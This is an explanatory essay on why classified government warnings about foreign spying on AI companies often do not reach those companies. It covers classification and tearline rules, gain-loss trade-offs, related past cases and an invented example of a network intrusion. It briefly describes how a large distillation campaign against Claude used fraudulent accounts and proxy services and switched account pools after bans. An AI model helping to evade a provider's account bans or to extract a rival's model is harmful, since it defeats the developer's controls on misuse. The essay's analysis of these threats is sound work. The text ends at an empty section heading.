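# Why Classified Warnings About State Spying Often Do Not Reach AI Companies

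## What do governments know about spying on AI companies, and who would need to know it?

A few companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, develop the world's most capable AI models. Some foreign governments try to steal from these frontier AI companies by hacking, recruiting employees and other means. The intelligence agencies of the United States and its allies collect information about such operations. They classify much of it, so officials may show it only to people the government has approved. Most of the people who would have to act on a warning lack this approval, so a government can know that a company is under attack while the staff who could stop the attack do not.

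### What spies want from an AI company, and how they go after it

The target that gets the most attention is a model's weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces and that makes up the finished model. Someone with a copy can run the model without the cost of developing it and without the developer's controls on its use. Spies also have reason to want the methods behind a model: how a company trains it, how it makes thousands of chips work as one machine, and what its researchers have found but not published. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports a December 2026 warning from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for electronic spying, that some of those unpublished findings threaten current encryption. Spies also want access to staff, because an employee can pass on methods from memory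 and can log in to systems that an outsider would have to break into.

In testimony to the House Intelligence Committee, David Feith, a fellow at the Hudson Institute think tank, divided the routes for spying on AI companies into cyber penetration, insiders and distillation (*A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*). These categories are useful because a company can see far more of some routes than of others.

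A company may not notice a well-run network intrusion. The research institute RAND rates how well developers protect their model weights on a five-level scale. Level 3 keeps out criminal groups, while only levels 4 and 5 are meant to stop state attackers. According to Faisal, the Financial Times reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts both below it. Anthropic objected that RAND made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But in an August risk report, the company had described sophisticated insiders, and state hackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. If these accounts are right, an intelligence agency, rather than the victim,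 may well have the first evidence of such an attack.

The best documented insider case involves Leon (Linwei) Ding, a software engineer at Google. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material from Google's network to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's custom AI chips, the software that coordinates thousands of them, and a network card that links them. Over the same period, Ding was secretly discussing a job as chief technology officer with one Chinese company and founding another. He moved the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned. A San Francisco jury convicted him in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft.

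The espionage offense requires an intention to benefit a foreign government, and an intelligence officer does not have to direct the theft. An FBI official said that Ding stole "on behalf of China's government", but the trial evidence that the department lists does not include an intelligence officer giving him instructions. It concerns his intention to help two entities that the Chinese government controls and a government talent plan in Shanghai, to which he applied with a promise to help China catch up in computing power.

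In other cases, state involvement is even less clear. Before its shares began trading in November 2026, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the sentence and adds that the filing also warns of state-backed actors and competitors pressuring employees after they join. The sentence about false identities names no state, and people also lie about who they are simply to get a salary. In October 2026, the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of planting a listening device in a conference room. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reported that the Justice Department alleges the engineer was communicating with a member of the Saudi royal family. This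 is an allegation of contact rather than state sponsorship, and the engineer has pleaded not guilty.

Distillation leaves the most evidence with the victim. Developers legitimately use it to train a small model on the answers of a larger one. In the illicit form, a developer covertly does this at scale with a rival's model. The rival's servers handle every query, so the rival can count them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) traces over 151 million exchanges with the company's model Claude, all between May and July 2026, to operators affiliated with the Chinese firm Alibaba. The traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. It came through proxy services that open accounts with false identities and stolen cards, and when Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, Alibaba shifted to another. Anthropic attributes campaigns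 of this kind to seven labs based in China, but not to the Chinese government.

Companies have responded with precautions that require no secret information. Constantin, relaying a Financial Times report of November 2026, describes "tented spaces" and turnstiles at OpenAI, where visitors and staff now have meeting rooms in separate areas. At Meta, the building that houses the Superintelligence Lab is closed to other employees, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic has recruited people from the intelligence agencies to monitor its own staff. Ma cites figures from the workforce data firm Revelio Labs showing that Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026, up from 14 the year before, and OpenAI hired 22, up from nine. These measures give a little protection against every spy, but a specific warning would also give a company reason to look at one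 engineer, server or applicant out of thousands.

### What an agency can see that a company cannot

An intelligence agency can collect information from the attacker's side. It may intercept a foreign spy service's messages, recruit someone inside it, or break into the servers its hackers use. It can then learn who is on the target list and who gave the order, sometimes before anything has happened at the company. A company's security team has only its own logs, its own staff and whatever commercial researchers can tell it. Feith argues that states have "capabilities and intelligence that no private company can match" and that Washington should set up lasting channels for sharing classified threat information with the labs.

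It is hard for outsiders to judge how much agencies know about operations against AI companies, because the public mostly sees conclusions. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief science and technology adviser, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026). His memo referred to information the government had and committed the administration to sharing information, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). An advisory on distillation followed in September.

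The Nvidia case gives a rare glimpse of the underlying evidence at a company whose chips many AI companies depend on. According to reports that Ma summarizes, US officials believe that China's Ministry of State Security recruited a business executive with whom Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, had a relationship. Surveillance reportedly showed the executive passing information to Beijing. China denies any espionage, Huang disputes that the person was a Chinese asset, and Nvidia's board does not think that company secrets got out. The reported evidence came from watching someone who presumably did not know about the surveillance, and secrecy rules exist largely to keep such targets from finding out.

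The agencies may also not be looking very hard for this spying. Former national security adviser H.R. McMaster told a House Intelligence Committee hearing in July 2026 that work against foreign spies had "lagged way behind", partly because counterterrorism had drawn resources away after 2001. The White House has told national security agencies to help protect American AI but has not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework for it like the one for quantum research, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). Some warnings may be missing because nobody collected the intelligence, and changing the secrecy rules would not produce them.

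### The rules that hold a report back

Suppose the NSA intercepts a message in which a foreign intelligence officer names a promising contact on the model-training team of an American AI company. Several rules determine who may read the message.

The first is the classification level. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets three levels based on how much a leak could harm national security: "damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. The intercept would probably be Top Secret, because a leak would show the foreign service that the NSA can read its messages, and the service would change how it communicates. The engineer's name would not justify that level by itself.

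Intelligence from especially sensitive sources is restricted by more than its classification level. It is handled as sensitive compartmented information, which has separate compartments for intercepted communications, human sources and other types of intelligence. Even someone with a Top Secret clearance needs specific approval for each compartment, and may read the material only in a room accredited for it, known as a SCIF.

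Having both a clearance and access to the relevant compartment is also not enough. The order sets three conditions for access to any classified information: the government has found the person eligible, the person has signed a nondisclosure agreement, and the person has a need-to-know, meaning that a specific official task requires the information. An NSA analyst who works on another region doesn't meet the third condition. A former intelligence officer who now runs security at an AI company doesn't meet it either, unless there is some special arrangement.

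Originator control also restricts sharing. The agency that produced a report can mark it so that recipients need its permission to pass it on or extract any part of it. The agency that has a relationship with a company is often not the one that decides whether to share the report. Suppose the NSA sends the intercept to the FBI, which investigates espionage inside the United States and has agents who know the company. The FBI needs the NSA's permission to share the contents with the company, and in general the NSA would also have to agree to any lower classification.

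These rules rest on a legal duty under the National Security Act, which requires the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, to protect intelligence sources and methods from unauthorized disclosure. "Sources and methods" covers the people, intercepts, network accesses and techniques that intelligence comes from. A criminal law also covers intercepts, with up to ten years in prison for anyone who knowingly discloses communications intelligence to an unauthorized person. The duty depends on how the government learned a fact much more than on how dramatic the fact is. An internet address that anyone could look up may be highly classified if the government could learn that it matters only by being inside the attacker's network.

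### Who at the company would have to act

A warning is of use only to someone who can do something with it, and in a company that is rarely one person.

| Who | What they can do | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Network defenders | Search logs, block connections, patch software, reset accounts | Indicators (technical signs of an intrusion, such as an internet address or a file fingerprint), the product or flaw under attack, rough dates |
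| Insider-risk staff | Review a person's downloads and access, interview the person, restrict the account | A name, or enough detail to narrow the search to a few people; what the spies asked for |
| Recruiters | Check an identity again, stop a hire | The false name, or the pattern in the documents, references or interviews |
| Building security | Sweep rooms for devices, turn away a visitor or contractor | Place, time and method; what the person or device looks like |
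| Executives | Spend money, delay a release, suspend someone, change their own habits | How serious and how certain the warning is; who is approaching them, if they are the target |

Network defenders can do good work with a bare list of addresses, without knowing which country is behind them or how anyone found out. Insider-risk staff, however, need the employee's name. Without it, they learn only that a foreign service is interested in the training team, which the company could have guessed. In the Ding case, the useful facts would have been that this particular engineer had undisclosed dealings with two Chinese companies and that documents were leaving through a personal account. Google could in principle have seen the documents leaving, but the dealings were the sort of thing that happens abroad, out of a company's sight.

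Executives need less technical detail, but they need stronger reasons to believe a warning. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative whom Ma quotes, says an approach may start with a business introduction, drinks at a conference or a dating app, and seldom with a request for secrets. By the time a security officer objects, the executive "may already be emotionally invested and unwilling to listen." A vague warning from an unnamed agency is unlikely to change that executive's mind.

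The table also understates the number of people involved. *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that OpenAI has advertised for a senior investigator who must work with human resources, lawyers and the IT department, and with the police where necessary. In the same advertisement, OpenAI asks for a US government security clearance. A clearance would help the investigator hear a secret, but not repeat it to the lawyer who has to approve a suspension or the administrator who has to lock the account, unless they also had access to it.

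### Ways across the barrier

There are two basic ways to get the warning about the training team to the company. One is to lower the warning's classification. The NSA could remove whatever points to the intercept and release the rest at a lower level, or unclassified, so that the company's staff can read and share it. How useful it is to them depends on whether the engineer's name is left in.

The other option is to give the recipient more access. The government could grant the company's head of security a clearance, or temporary access for a single briefing, and then disclose the name. The head of security would then know whom to worry about but would still be barred from telling the engineer's manager why.

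A third way is for the government to give the secret to a trusted party that acts on it for the company, so the company never sees it. For example, an internet provider with cleared staff could check the company's traffic against a classified list of hostile addresses and block the matches. This suits addresses and file fingerprints, which a machine can match. It would not help with the contact on the training team, whose network traffic may look like everyone else's.

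## Why would an agency not warn a company it knows is being targeted?

With any of the three ways of delivering the warning, the foreign service may work out that someone warned the company, and from that how the NSA knew. Officials therefore weigh what they would gain by using or sharing a piece of intelligence against the future collection they might lose, a comparison they call intelligence gain-loss. They may decide against a warning even when everyone involved believes the threat is real.

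### How a warning can give away its source

Suppose the NSA tells the company that an intercepted message names an engineer on the training team, and the company sensibly suspends the engineer's account and asks for an interview. The engineer stops replying to the foreign intelligence officer, or tells the officer what happened. The officer's superiors will want to know how the company found out. If the engineer had already downloaded thousands of files, they may blame carelessness. But if the engineer had not taken anything, the company had nothing to notice, so the leak was probably on their side. Only a few people knew the name, and they had discussed it over one messaging system. The service abandons that system, and the NSA loses whatever else it could have learned from it, perhaps including the names of officers' contacts at other companies.

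Network defense can give a source away in the same way. An agency might break into a hacking group's server and copy a list of thirty internet addresses that the group plans to attack from. If a company blocks all thirty in one afternoon, including some that have never been used, the hackers will realize that somebody has the list. They will move to new servers, which the agency will have to find and break into. If the company blocks only the three addresses that appear in its own logs, the hackers can attribute the blocking to competent defenders.

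The risk of warning a company depends on whether the adversary can find an innocent explanation for what the company does in response. An agency can't easily predict this, because the adversary knows things the agency doesn't, such as how few people knew the secret.

In *Out of the Shadows*, a study of US intelligence sharing over Ukraine, Jones (2026) similarly points out that each public release identifies a person or organization that the United States is secretly watching, and that target can then take precautions. After the Ukraine releases, Russian agencies had to spend time hunting for double agents. Russian officers were also unsettled that their plans had come out, according to US intercepts. Those intercepts suggest that the United States could still read some Russian messages after the releases, so an adversary that knows it is being watched may still fail to stop it.

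### A rule for deciding

The comparison can be put as a simple rule: warn if d × L is greater than q × V.

- d is the cut in the operation's chance of success if the company gets the warning.
- L is the loss if the operation succeeds.
- q is the added chance of losing the source because of the warning.
- V is the future value of the source.

The left side is the average loss that the warning prevents, and the right side is the average value of the intelligence the agency loses by giving the warning. L and V have to be in the same units, which is a large assumption because neither stolen model weights nor intercepts have established prices.

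The numbers in this table are invented. They set L at 100 and V at 200.

| Warning | d | q | Expected gain | Expected cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.3 | 0.2 | 30 | 40 | Withhold |
| Sanitized | 0.15 | 0.02 | 15 | 4 | Warn |
| Sanitized, but the agency counts only a quarter of the company's loss | 0.15 | 0.02 | 3.75 | 4 | Withhold |

Sanitizing a warning means removing or blurring the details that would reveal how the agency got the information. Here it halves the protection the warning provides but cuts the risk to the source by nine-tenths, so the sanitized warning is worth giving even though the full one wasn't. Agencies often do this with a tearline, a portion of a report written so that more people can receive it.

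The table's last row shows how much of the company's loss the agency must count for each warning to pass. With these numbers, the sanitized warning passes only if the agency counts at least 27% of that loss. The full warning passes only if the agency values the loss at a third more than the company itself does.

Sanitizing also works much better for a list of hostile addresses than for the warning about the engineer, which is of little use without the name. If removing the name cut d to 0.03 rather than 0.15, warning the company would bring an expected gain of 3 and a loss of 4, so the agency would stay silent even if it counted the harm to the company in full.

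The model leaves out other reasons not to warn the company. The FBI may want to watch the engineer for a few months to identify the foreign officer and any other recruits, and a warning could end that investigation even if it didn't expose the intercept. The source may also belong to an ally. Exposing it could then make the ally unwilling to share anything else, and the NSA may not be free to decide whether to take that risk. In ABC News' *Preemptive, public US strikes winning intelligence war with Russia*, Harding, a former intelligence professional, lists the destruction of working relationships with other countries among the possible consequences of disclosure.

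All four quantities are also guesses. The foreign officer may have been boasting to a superior about an engineer who had only been polite at a conference, in which case the warning protects nothing and may ruin an innocent person's career. The risk can also build up over several warnings. An adversary who sees one company tighten its security may think nothing of it, but if five companies do so in the same month, it may look for what they have in common.

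### What the written rules require

The 2018 edition of the US Department of Defense's doctrine manual on cyberspace operations requires a gain-loss assessment "to the maximum extent practicable" before forces act in networks outside their own, because acting could expose intelligence sources and methods. It leaves that judgment to commanders. The manual also says that when a sophisticated state intruder is inside the military's own networks, gain-loss considerations may favor watching the intruder closely while limiting its movements, if circumstances allow.

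That advice makes sense for a commander who owns the network, can limit what the intruder reaches and will suffer if the intruder does damage. An agency watching an intruder in an AI company's network would be risking someone else's model. The manual doesn't cover that situation, but the agency would be similarly tempted to keep watching.

Intelligence Community Directive 191, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in July 2015, is the closest rule to a duty to warn a victim. Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agencies Have a “Duty to Warn” Endangered Persons* (2015) quotes its main provisions. An agency that acquires credible and specific information about an impending threat must warn the intended victim or whoever is responsible for protecting the victim. But the directive covers only threats of intentional killing, serious bodily injury and kidnapping.

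So the duty does not extend to theft. A company can count as a target, because the directive covers threats to an institution or a place of business, but the threat has to be violent. emptywheel's *How Does Duty to Warn Extend to Cyberattacks?* (2015) noted this combination of corporate victims and physical harm soon after the directive came out. A plot to bomb a data center would trigger the duty, and so would a plan to kidnap the engineer's relatives abroad, since the directive protects foreigners too. This directive would not require an agency to warn the company about a plan to recruit the engineer and copy the model's weights, though the agency could still choose to.

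An agency can waive even its duty to warn someone of a plan to kill them if the warning would "unduly endanger" sources, methods or intelligence operations. It can also deliver the warning anonymously. Rick Francona, a former intelligence officer, recalled that a CIA team in northern Iraq in 1995 had to warn an American missionary that Iran's Revolutionary Guards planned to kill him. The team said they were from the State Department. An agency might also warn an AI company anonymously, but the company's security chief would then have to persuade colleagues to suspend someone based on a tip from an unknown source.

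In 2026, the directive was still on *Intelligence Community Directives*, the official list kept by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Congress has built on it in the US Code's *Requirements with Respect to Duty to Warn Former Senior Officials*, which requires an agency that warns a US person inside the country to notify the FBI director immediately. Lawmakers said they were concerned about lethal plotting, mainly by Iran. They left the existing duty intact and did not extend it to espionage.

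The government does have a structured way to weigh the public's losses against its own for one kind of secret, software flaws that intelligence agencies have found but the makers don't know about. An agency can tell the maker, who will fix the flaw for everyone, or keep quiet and use it for spying. Several agencies make that choice together under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Its 2017 charter, the White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, favors disclosure unless there is "a demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. The charter also lists options in between, such as telling certain organizations how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw, or informing the maker indirectly.

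This process could help an AI company directly if state hackers were using such a flaw against it. It doesn't cover the warning about the engineer, but many decisions of that sort would change if they also started by requiring the agency that wants to keep the secret to justify doing so.

It is harder to say how well the process works. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports that the government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year. Ten of them were reconsidered cases from earlier years, so a decision to keep a flaw secret can be reversed. But as Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* notes, the government did not reveal how many flaws it kept secret, and 39 could be most of those it found or a small fraction. The NSA, which has an obvious interest in keeping some flaws secret, also runs the process's secretariat,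 according to Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes*. However, an official quoted in FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) said the government had "given up some really exquisite capabilities" by disclosing flaws.

### Two decisions and what they cost

The best known recent disclosures of intelligence came before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. By late 2021, American and British agencies had detailed intelligence pointing to an invasion. President Biden told officials to share as much as possible with allies and to make some of it public. Taipei Times' *The Phone Call* (2026) reports that officials from the different agencies could object to any item before its release. Avril Haines, then the Director of National Intelligence, said losing sources could "put people's lives at risk".

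*Inside the White House Program to Share America's Secrets* (Calabresi, 2024) describes how the White House tried to reduce the risk of exposing intelligence sources. Officials found commercial satellite photographs of the same Russian troop movements that spy satellites had recorded, and released them with a few details from the secret briefings. They also learned to ask for single facts, maps or graphics rather than whole reports. These methods gave Russia another possible explanation for what the Americans knew. A company's own logs might similarly give blocked hackers another explanation for how they were discovered.

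The releases did not stop the invasion, but John Kirby, a White House spokesman when Calabresi interviewed him, said they had delayed it by at least a week. Jones judged that they deprived Russia of some surprise and helped to unite NATO. It is much less clear how much damage they did, because an agency that loses a source has good reason not to announce it. Jones considers the danger to sources significant even when officials vet a release carefully. William Burns, who ran the CIA at the time, wanted such disclosures to remain the exception.

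Hiding the sources may also have made the warnings less convincing. *The Phone Call* quotes a European foreign minister who said the Americans warned their allies but told them, "You have to take our word for it." Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, rejected the idea that sharing some withheld item would have changed minds. He said the allies thought an invasion made no sense. He is probably right about at least some of them. France's ambassador to Ukraine said the French had the same information about the troops but disagreed about what Putin was thinking. But those governments could check the American account against the work of their own intelligence services. A company that receives a vague warning about its staff usually has much less to check it against.

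In the summer of 2021 the FBI withheld help from the victims of a criminal attack. A Russia-based gang called REvil had used ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, against the Florida software company Kaseya and, through it, between 800 and 1,500 businesses. The FBI obtained a key that could unlock the files but kept it for nearly three weeks, according to a letter from the House Oversight Committee (2021) asking the bureau to explain why.

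The FBI had obtained the key through access to the gang's servers. Schneier on Security's *FBI Had the REvil Decryption Key*, quoting the Washington Post, says that the FBI withheld the key because it was planning an operation against the gang and did not want to tip it off. Other agencies agreed to the delay, and a government assessment had found the harm less severe than officials first feared. Analysts put the victims' avoidable recovery costs in the millions of dollars. ITPro's *US wants answers over FBI delay in helping Kaseya ransomware victims* reports that REvil's platform went offline before the FBI could act.

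With hindsight, the FBI should have released the key at once. But the agencies' decision to withhold it may have been reasonable at the time, since a successful operation might have spared many future victims. Jim Langevin, a congressman who worked on cybersecurity, told the FBI's director that helping victims recover should come before disrupting gangs, according to SC Media. REvil was a criminal gang, and its victims already knew about the attack, so the case is only a partial guide to state spying. But it is one of the few in which outsiders learned both what an agency withheld and roughly how much harm that did.

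### The case for silence, and whose losses count

The argument for secrecy is stronger than it looks to an AI company, which sees only the one theft that a warning could have prevented. The warning could also expose a source that may be reporting on weapons programs, a planned invasion and operations against twenty other companies. Without that source, the agency may be unable to warn the next company, and it will never find out which warnings it could have given. It may need years to recruit another person inside a foreign spy service, and the exposed source may be imprisoned or killed.

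The warning may also achieve little. A foreign service that loses access to one engineer can approach another, this time over a channel that the NSA can't read. The model's d measures how much the warning reduces this operation's chance of success, so it overstates the benefit if the service tries again unseen. Freethink's *The future of classified intelligence may be sharing it* raises the same worry about public releases, which may expose surveillance and accomplish little else.

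An agency may also worry that the company can't keep the warning secret. Jones notes that Russia had penetrated Ukraine's intelligence services and monitored its military's communications, which made it riskier to share intelligence with Ukraine. If the assessments of AI companies' defenses described earlier are right, a state hacker might be able to read a company's emails about what the NSA has told it.

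All this justifies a large V and sometimes a large q, but not a small L. The main objection to leaving the decision with the originator is that the originator has weak reasons to count L in full. When an agency loses a source, it loses reports that its own staff need and may have to explain the loss to the White House. When a foreign service steals from a company, the company bears most of the loss. Secrecy also hides the decision, because a company that never hears of the intelligence can't complain that nobody shared it. An agency can therefore follow the gain-loss rule carefully, with honest estimates, and still withhold too much, as in the table's last row.

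It is uncertain how far this happens in practice, since agencies also have reasons to warn companies. The FBI exists partly to protect victims, the NSA has a defensive mission as well as a spying one, and the congressional letters about Kaseya show that withholding can embarrass an agency if the story gets out. But the Ukraine releases suggest that an agency's willingness to disclose intelligence depends on who is asking. Before them, ODNI received one or two requests a month to lower the classification of intelligence. By early 2024 it sometimes received many more than that in a day, according to Calabresi. Officers who had classified the material were reluctant at first, but became more willing after seeing how the White House used it. The intelligence agencies kept the final decision throughout. The approach of a war would by itself justify more disclosure. Still, these requests came from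 the president's own staff, who knew what the intelligence said, while an AI company can't ask for a report that it doesn't know exists.

The size of L is also open to dispute. When a foreign government steals a model, the company isn't the only one harmed. The United States loses whatever advantage the model gave it, and the public may suffer from what the thief does with the copy. An agency might overlook these wider losses and discount the theft as a commercial loss for a rich company. For the most capable models, the wider losses could exceed the company's own, and an agency that counted them would sometimes have to warn the company even at real risk to a good source.

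## How is a classified report rewritten so that a company can receive it?

Once an agency decides to warn a company, someone has to write a version of the report that the company may read. This version is usually a tearline, so called because it is separated from the sensitive part of the document and can be "torn off" and passed on. Congress pushed agencies toward the practice in 2004 through an intelligence reform law that called for guidelines to put information "in its most shareable form", as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Directive Promotes Use of “Tearline” Documents*.

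The current rules are in ODNI's Intelligence Community Directive 209, *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, dated September 6, 2012. The Federation of American Scientists' list of publicly disclosed directives shows no amendment or replacement, and it includes changes to other directives as late as March 2025. ODNI's archived website also lists the directive, but has a notice that intelligence community policies are under review, so the rules may change.

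### Who writes a tearline, and who may ask for one

Under the directive, a tearline conveys the main content of a more restricted report but leaves out anything that would reveal sensitive sources, methods or operations. The tearline can still be classified. A Secret tearline from a Top Secret report meets the definition, although most people at an AI company couldn't read it.

The originator writes the tearline. A report must include one if it contains threat information and the originator has restricted its onward sharing. Exceptions include the president's daily brief, periodic digests and "all-source finished products", which are analyses that combine several kinds of intelligence. The last exception matters for AI companies because analysts may only realize that a foreign service is targeting a company after combining an intercept with evidence from a hacked server, and the resulting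 analysis can go out without a tearline. Anyone who receives the analysis can still ask for one.

Suppose an FBI agent reads about an intrusion at an AI company in an NSA report. The FBI sends a request to the NSA's designated contact for tearlines, explains who would receive the text and why, and marks the request routine or urgent. The NSA should generally answer a routine request within seven days. It has 24 hours to answer an urgent one, which the FBI must justify by citing an imminent or immediate threat to US persons or to the country, including its critical infrastructure. American intelligence rules generally treat a company incorporated in the United States as a US person, so a theft in progress could qualify. The FBI can also propose wording, which the NSA must try to accommodate, but the NSA makes the final decision.

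The NSA can meet these deadlines by refusing the request. It must give a reason, but the directive does not list acceptable reasons. The FBI can then appeal to the head of the NSA or a senior deputy. If that fails, the head of either agency can take the dispute to the Director of National Intelligence. The directive sets no deadline for either stage, so even if the NSA refuses an urgent request within a day, the appeal could still be pending when the theft is over.

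Companies have no role in this procedure, so an AI company has to persuade an agency such as the FBI to ask on its behalf. If its security team notices strange logins, it can give the FBI the addresses they came from and ask whether anyone in the government recognizes them. But a company that has noticed nothing won't know there is a report to ask about.

The government has tried to reduce this problem for cyber threats. ODNI, DHS, DOD and DOJ's *Sharing of Cyber Threat Indicators and Defensive Measures by the Federal Government* (2016) describes how the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity center kept a standing list of the information it and its private partners most wanted. Other agencies could check their reports against the list. The center could also ask people at companies who had security clearances which information to get released. This helps, but someone in the government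 still has to read the report and connect it to the company. Intelligence reports often replace an American company's name with a phrase such as "a US technology company", and an official who needs the name has to request it under separate ODNI guidance from 2018.

The FBI also can't request a tearline for a report it hasn't seen. Banco and Landay (2026) reported in *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* that intelligence sharing with Congress and across the federal government had slowed and sometimes stopped temporarily, citing eight current and former officials and people briefed on the matter. Their report is about Iran and other global threats, so it is only weak evidence about warnings to AI companies.

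### What a tearline may leave out

The directive lists eight categories of information that an originator may exclude from a tearline. They include covert action, details that identify a source, and information that a court has ordered an agency not to share. Three others cover much of what agencies are likely to know about spying on AI companies.

The broadest category is counterintelligence information. The directive does not define the term, but one of its legal foundations does. Executive Order 12333, the basic order on US intelligence, defines it to include information gathered to identify or protect against espionage and sabotage on behalf of foreign powers. By that definition, everything in a report about a foreign service spying on an AI company is counterintelligence information. A report about a criminal gang breaking into the same company for ransom usually would not qualify.

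The exclusion makes sense because counterintelligence reports may name suspects, double agents and open investigations, and a tearline about a suspect could reach that suspect. But it applies equally to the name of an employee under investigation and to a stolen password that hackers are using.

Originators may also leave out sensitive compartmented information, which probably includes most of what the NSA learns from a foreign service's messages. A tearline is supposed to separate the substance of a report from its source, but that is impossible when the substance reveals the source. For example, an engineer's name can reveal the source if only a few people knew it.

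Another category is information from a foreign government that has restricted its use. State hackers attack companies in many countries, so an ally may well have part of the evidence. The NSA would then need the ally's consent to use it, and the directive's 24-hour limit doesn't bind the ally. A separate category covers sensitive sources in foreign partner services.

The directive says that originators "may" exclude these categories, so it allows them to write a detailed warning about espionage, but also to remove nearly everything useful.

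One rule is much more favorable to companies. A report must include an unclassified tearline if it contains unevaluated threat information that identifies specific US persons, domestic targets, locations in the United States or methods of attack. "Unevaluated" presumably means analysts have not yet assessed the information. Unlike the duty to warn, this rule is not limited to violence, so on a plain reading it would cover a raw report that foreign hackers are inside a named AI company's network.

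It is unclear how much this rule helps in practice. The directive does not explain how the rule fits with the list of exclusions, so an agency could argue that its unclassified tearline may still omit counterintelligence information. That omission would make the tearline much less useful when the threat is espionage. The rule also stops applying once analysts have evaluated the report, so an agency can face a stronger requirement for a rumor than for a well-supported finding. This makes more sense for terrorism, where the police may need to hear about a possible bomb before anyone has checked the tip. The rule replaced a 2007 policy on domestic threat reports. The directive also orders the distribution of terrorism and homeland security information to local police and emergency responders, but it does not order anyone to send a tearline to a targeted company.

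An agency must also label the credibility of the source in a tearline written under this rule. The directive provides two labels, "undetermined" and "potentially credible". The agency must use "potentially credible" even when it has a basis for judging the source credible, so the strongest label still sounds doubtful to an executive deciding whether to shut down a server.

When a terrorism warning depends on a sensitive source, an agency can ask the National Counterterrorism Center to bring everyone concerned together to agree on the wording and the recipients. The directive provides no equivalent process for warnings about spying.

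### An invented example

In this example, every name and detail is made up. The NSA learns that a foreign service is getting into an AI company, Larkfield, through software that a contractor uses to service equipment remotely. The original report is Top Secret and compartmented, and the NSA controls who else may see it:

> On March 3 an officer of Country X's intelligence service told a superior over the service's internal messaging system that Country X's hackers had been inside Larkfield's network since February 20. They log in through FarDesk, the remote-access software that Orrin Cooling uses to service Larkfield's data center, with a password they stole from an Orrin technician. They have copied training code and expect to reach the model weights by March 31. An allied service with access to the hackers' rented server found three internet addresses there. The hackers have used two against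 Larkfield and are holding the third in reserve. We have high confidence in this account.

A tearline at the Secret level might read:

> Hackers from Country X's intelligence service have been inside Larkfield's network since late February. They use a stolen password to log in through FarDesk, which Orrin Cooling uses to service Larkfield's data center. They have copied training code and are trying to reach the model weights. They connect from the two internet addresses below. We have high confidence in this assessment.

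An unclassified version for all AI companies might read:

> Hackers working for a foreign government have entered a US AI company's network through a contractor's remote-access software. Companies should check contractors' accounts for unfamiliar logins this year, reset passwords and require a second proof of identity. We have high confidence in this information.

| Detail | Most public version that includes it | Why the writer cuts it | What Larkfield loses |
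|---|---|---|---|
| The officer's conversation | Top Secret | It shows that the NSA can read the messaging system | A reason to believe the warning |
| The start date, February 20 | Top Secret | It could help Country X identify the message | A more precise search of its logs |
| The target date, March 31 | Top Secret | Few people knew the plan | A sense of how urgent the problem is |
| The allied service's access | Top Secret | The ally would lose the server | Almost nothing it could use |
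| The third address | Top Secret | Larkfield could hardly know about an unused address without help | The chance to block it in advance |
| Country X | Secret | Naming the country invites questions about the evidence | A clue to the hackers' usual techniques |
| The stolen code and the attempt on the weights | Secret | They show the hackers how closely someone is watching | Knowledge of which servers to isolate first |
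| Larkfield, Orrin and FarDesk | Secret | The hackers would learn that someone had found this intrusion | The place to look |
| The two addresses already used | Secret | The hackers would abandon them, including for attacks on others | The quickest way to find the intrusion |

The unclassified version is accurate, but Larkfield's defenders probably knew most of it already. Suppose Larkfield has 40 contractors who log in through six programs. With the unclassified text, its staff would have to check all 40 contractors' accounts for logins since January. With the Secret text, they could start with one contractor and a few weeks of logs. If the hackers really will reach the weights by March 31, the time saved could determine whether the warning comes early enough to be useful.

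A better unclassified version is possible. Most of the last round of cuts are there in case the hackers read the text, which is a serious risk if the NSA publishes it. If an FBI agent instead gave a short note to Larkfield alone, it could name Orrin and FarDesk and include the two addresses already used. Those addresses should be in Larkfield's own logs, so the hackers could assume the company found them there. The third address would have to stay out. The agent should also deliver the note in person, since the hackers may be reading Larkfield's email.

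An unclassified note would fit existing policy. A 2013 executive order, which ODNI, DHS, DOD and DOJ cite, commits the government to "every reasonable effort" to produce timely unclassified reports that identify the specific target of a cyber threat. But Directive 209 doesn't guarantee the note. The Secret text already counts as a tearline, and the rule requiring an unclassified tearline no longer applies because the NSA has evaluated the report. Someone would probably have to ask for the note, and the NSA could refuse.

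### Writing for release from the start

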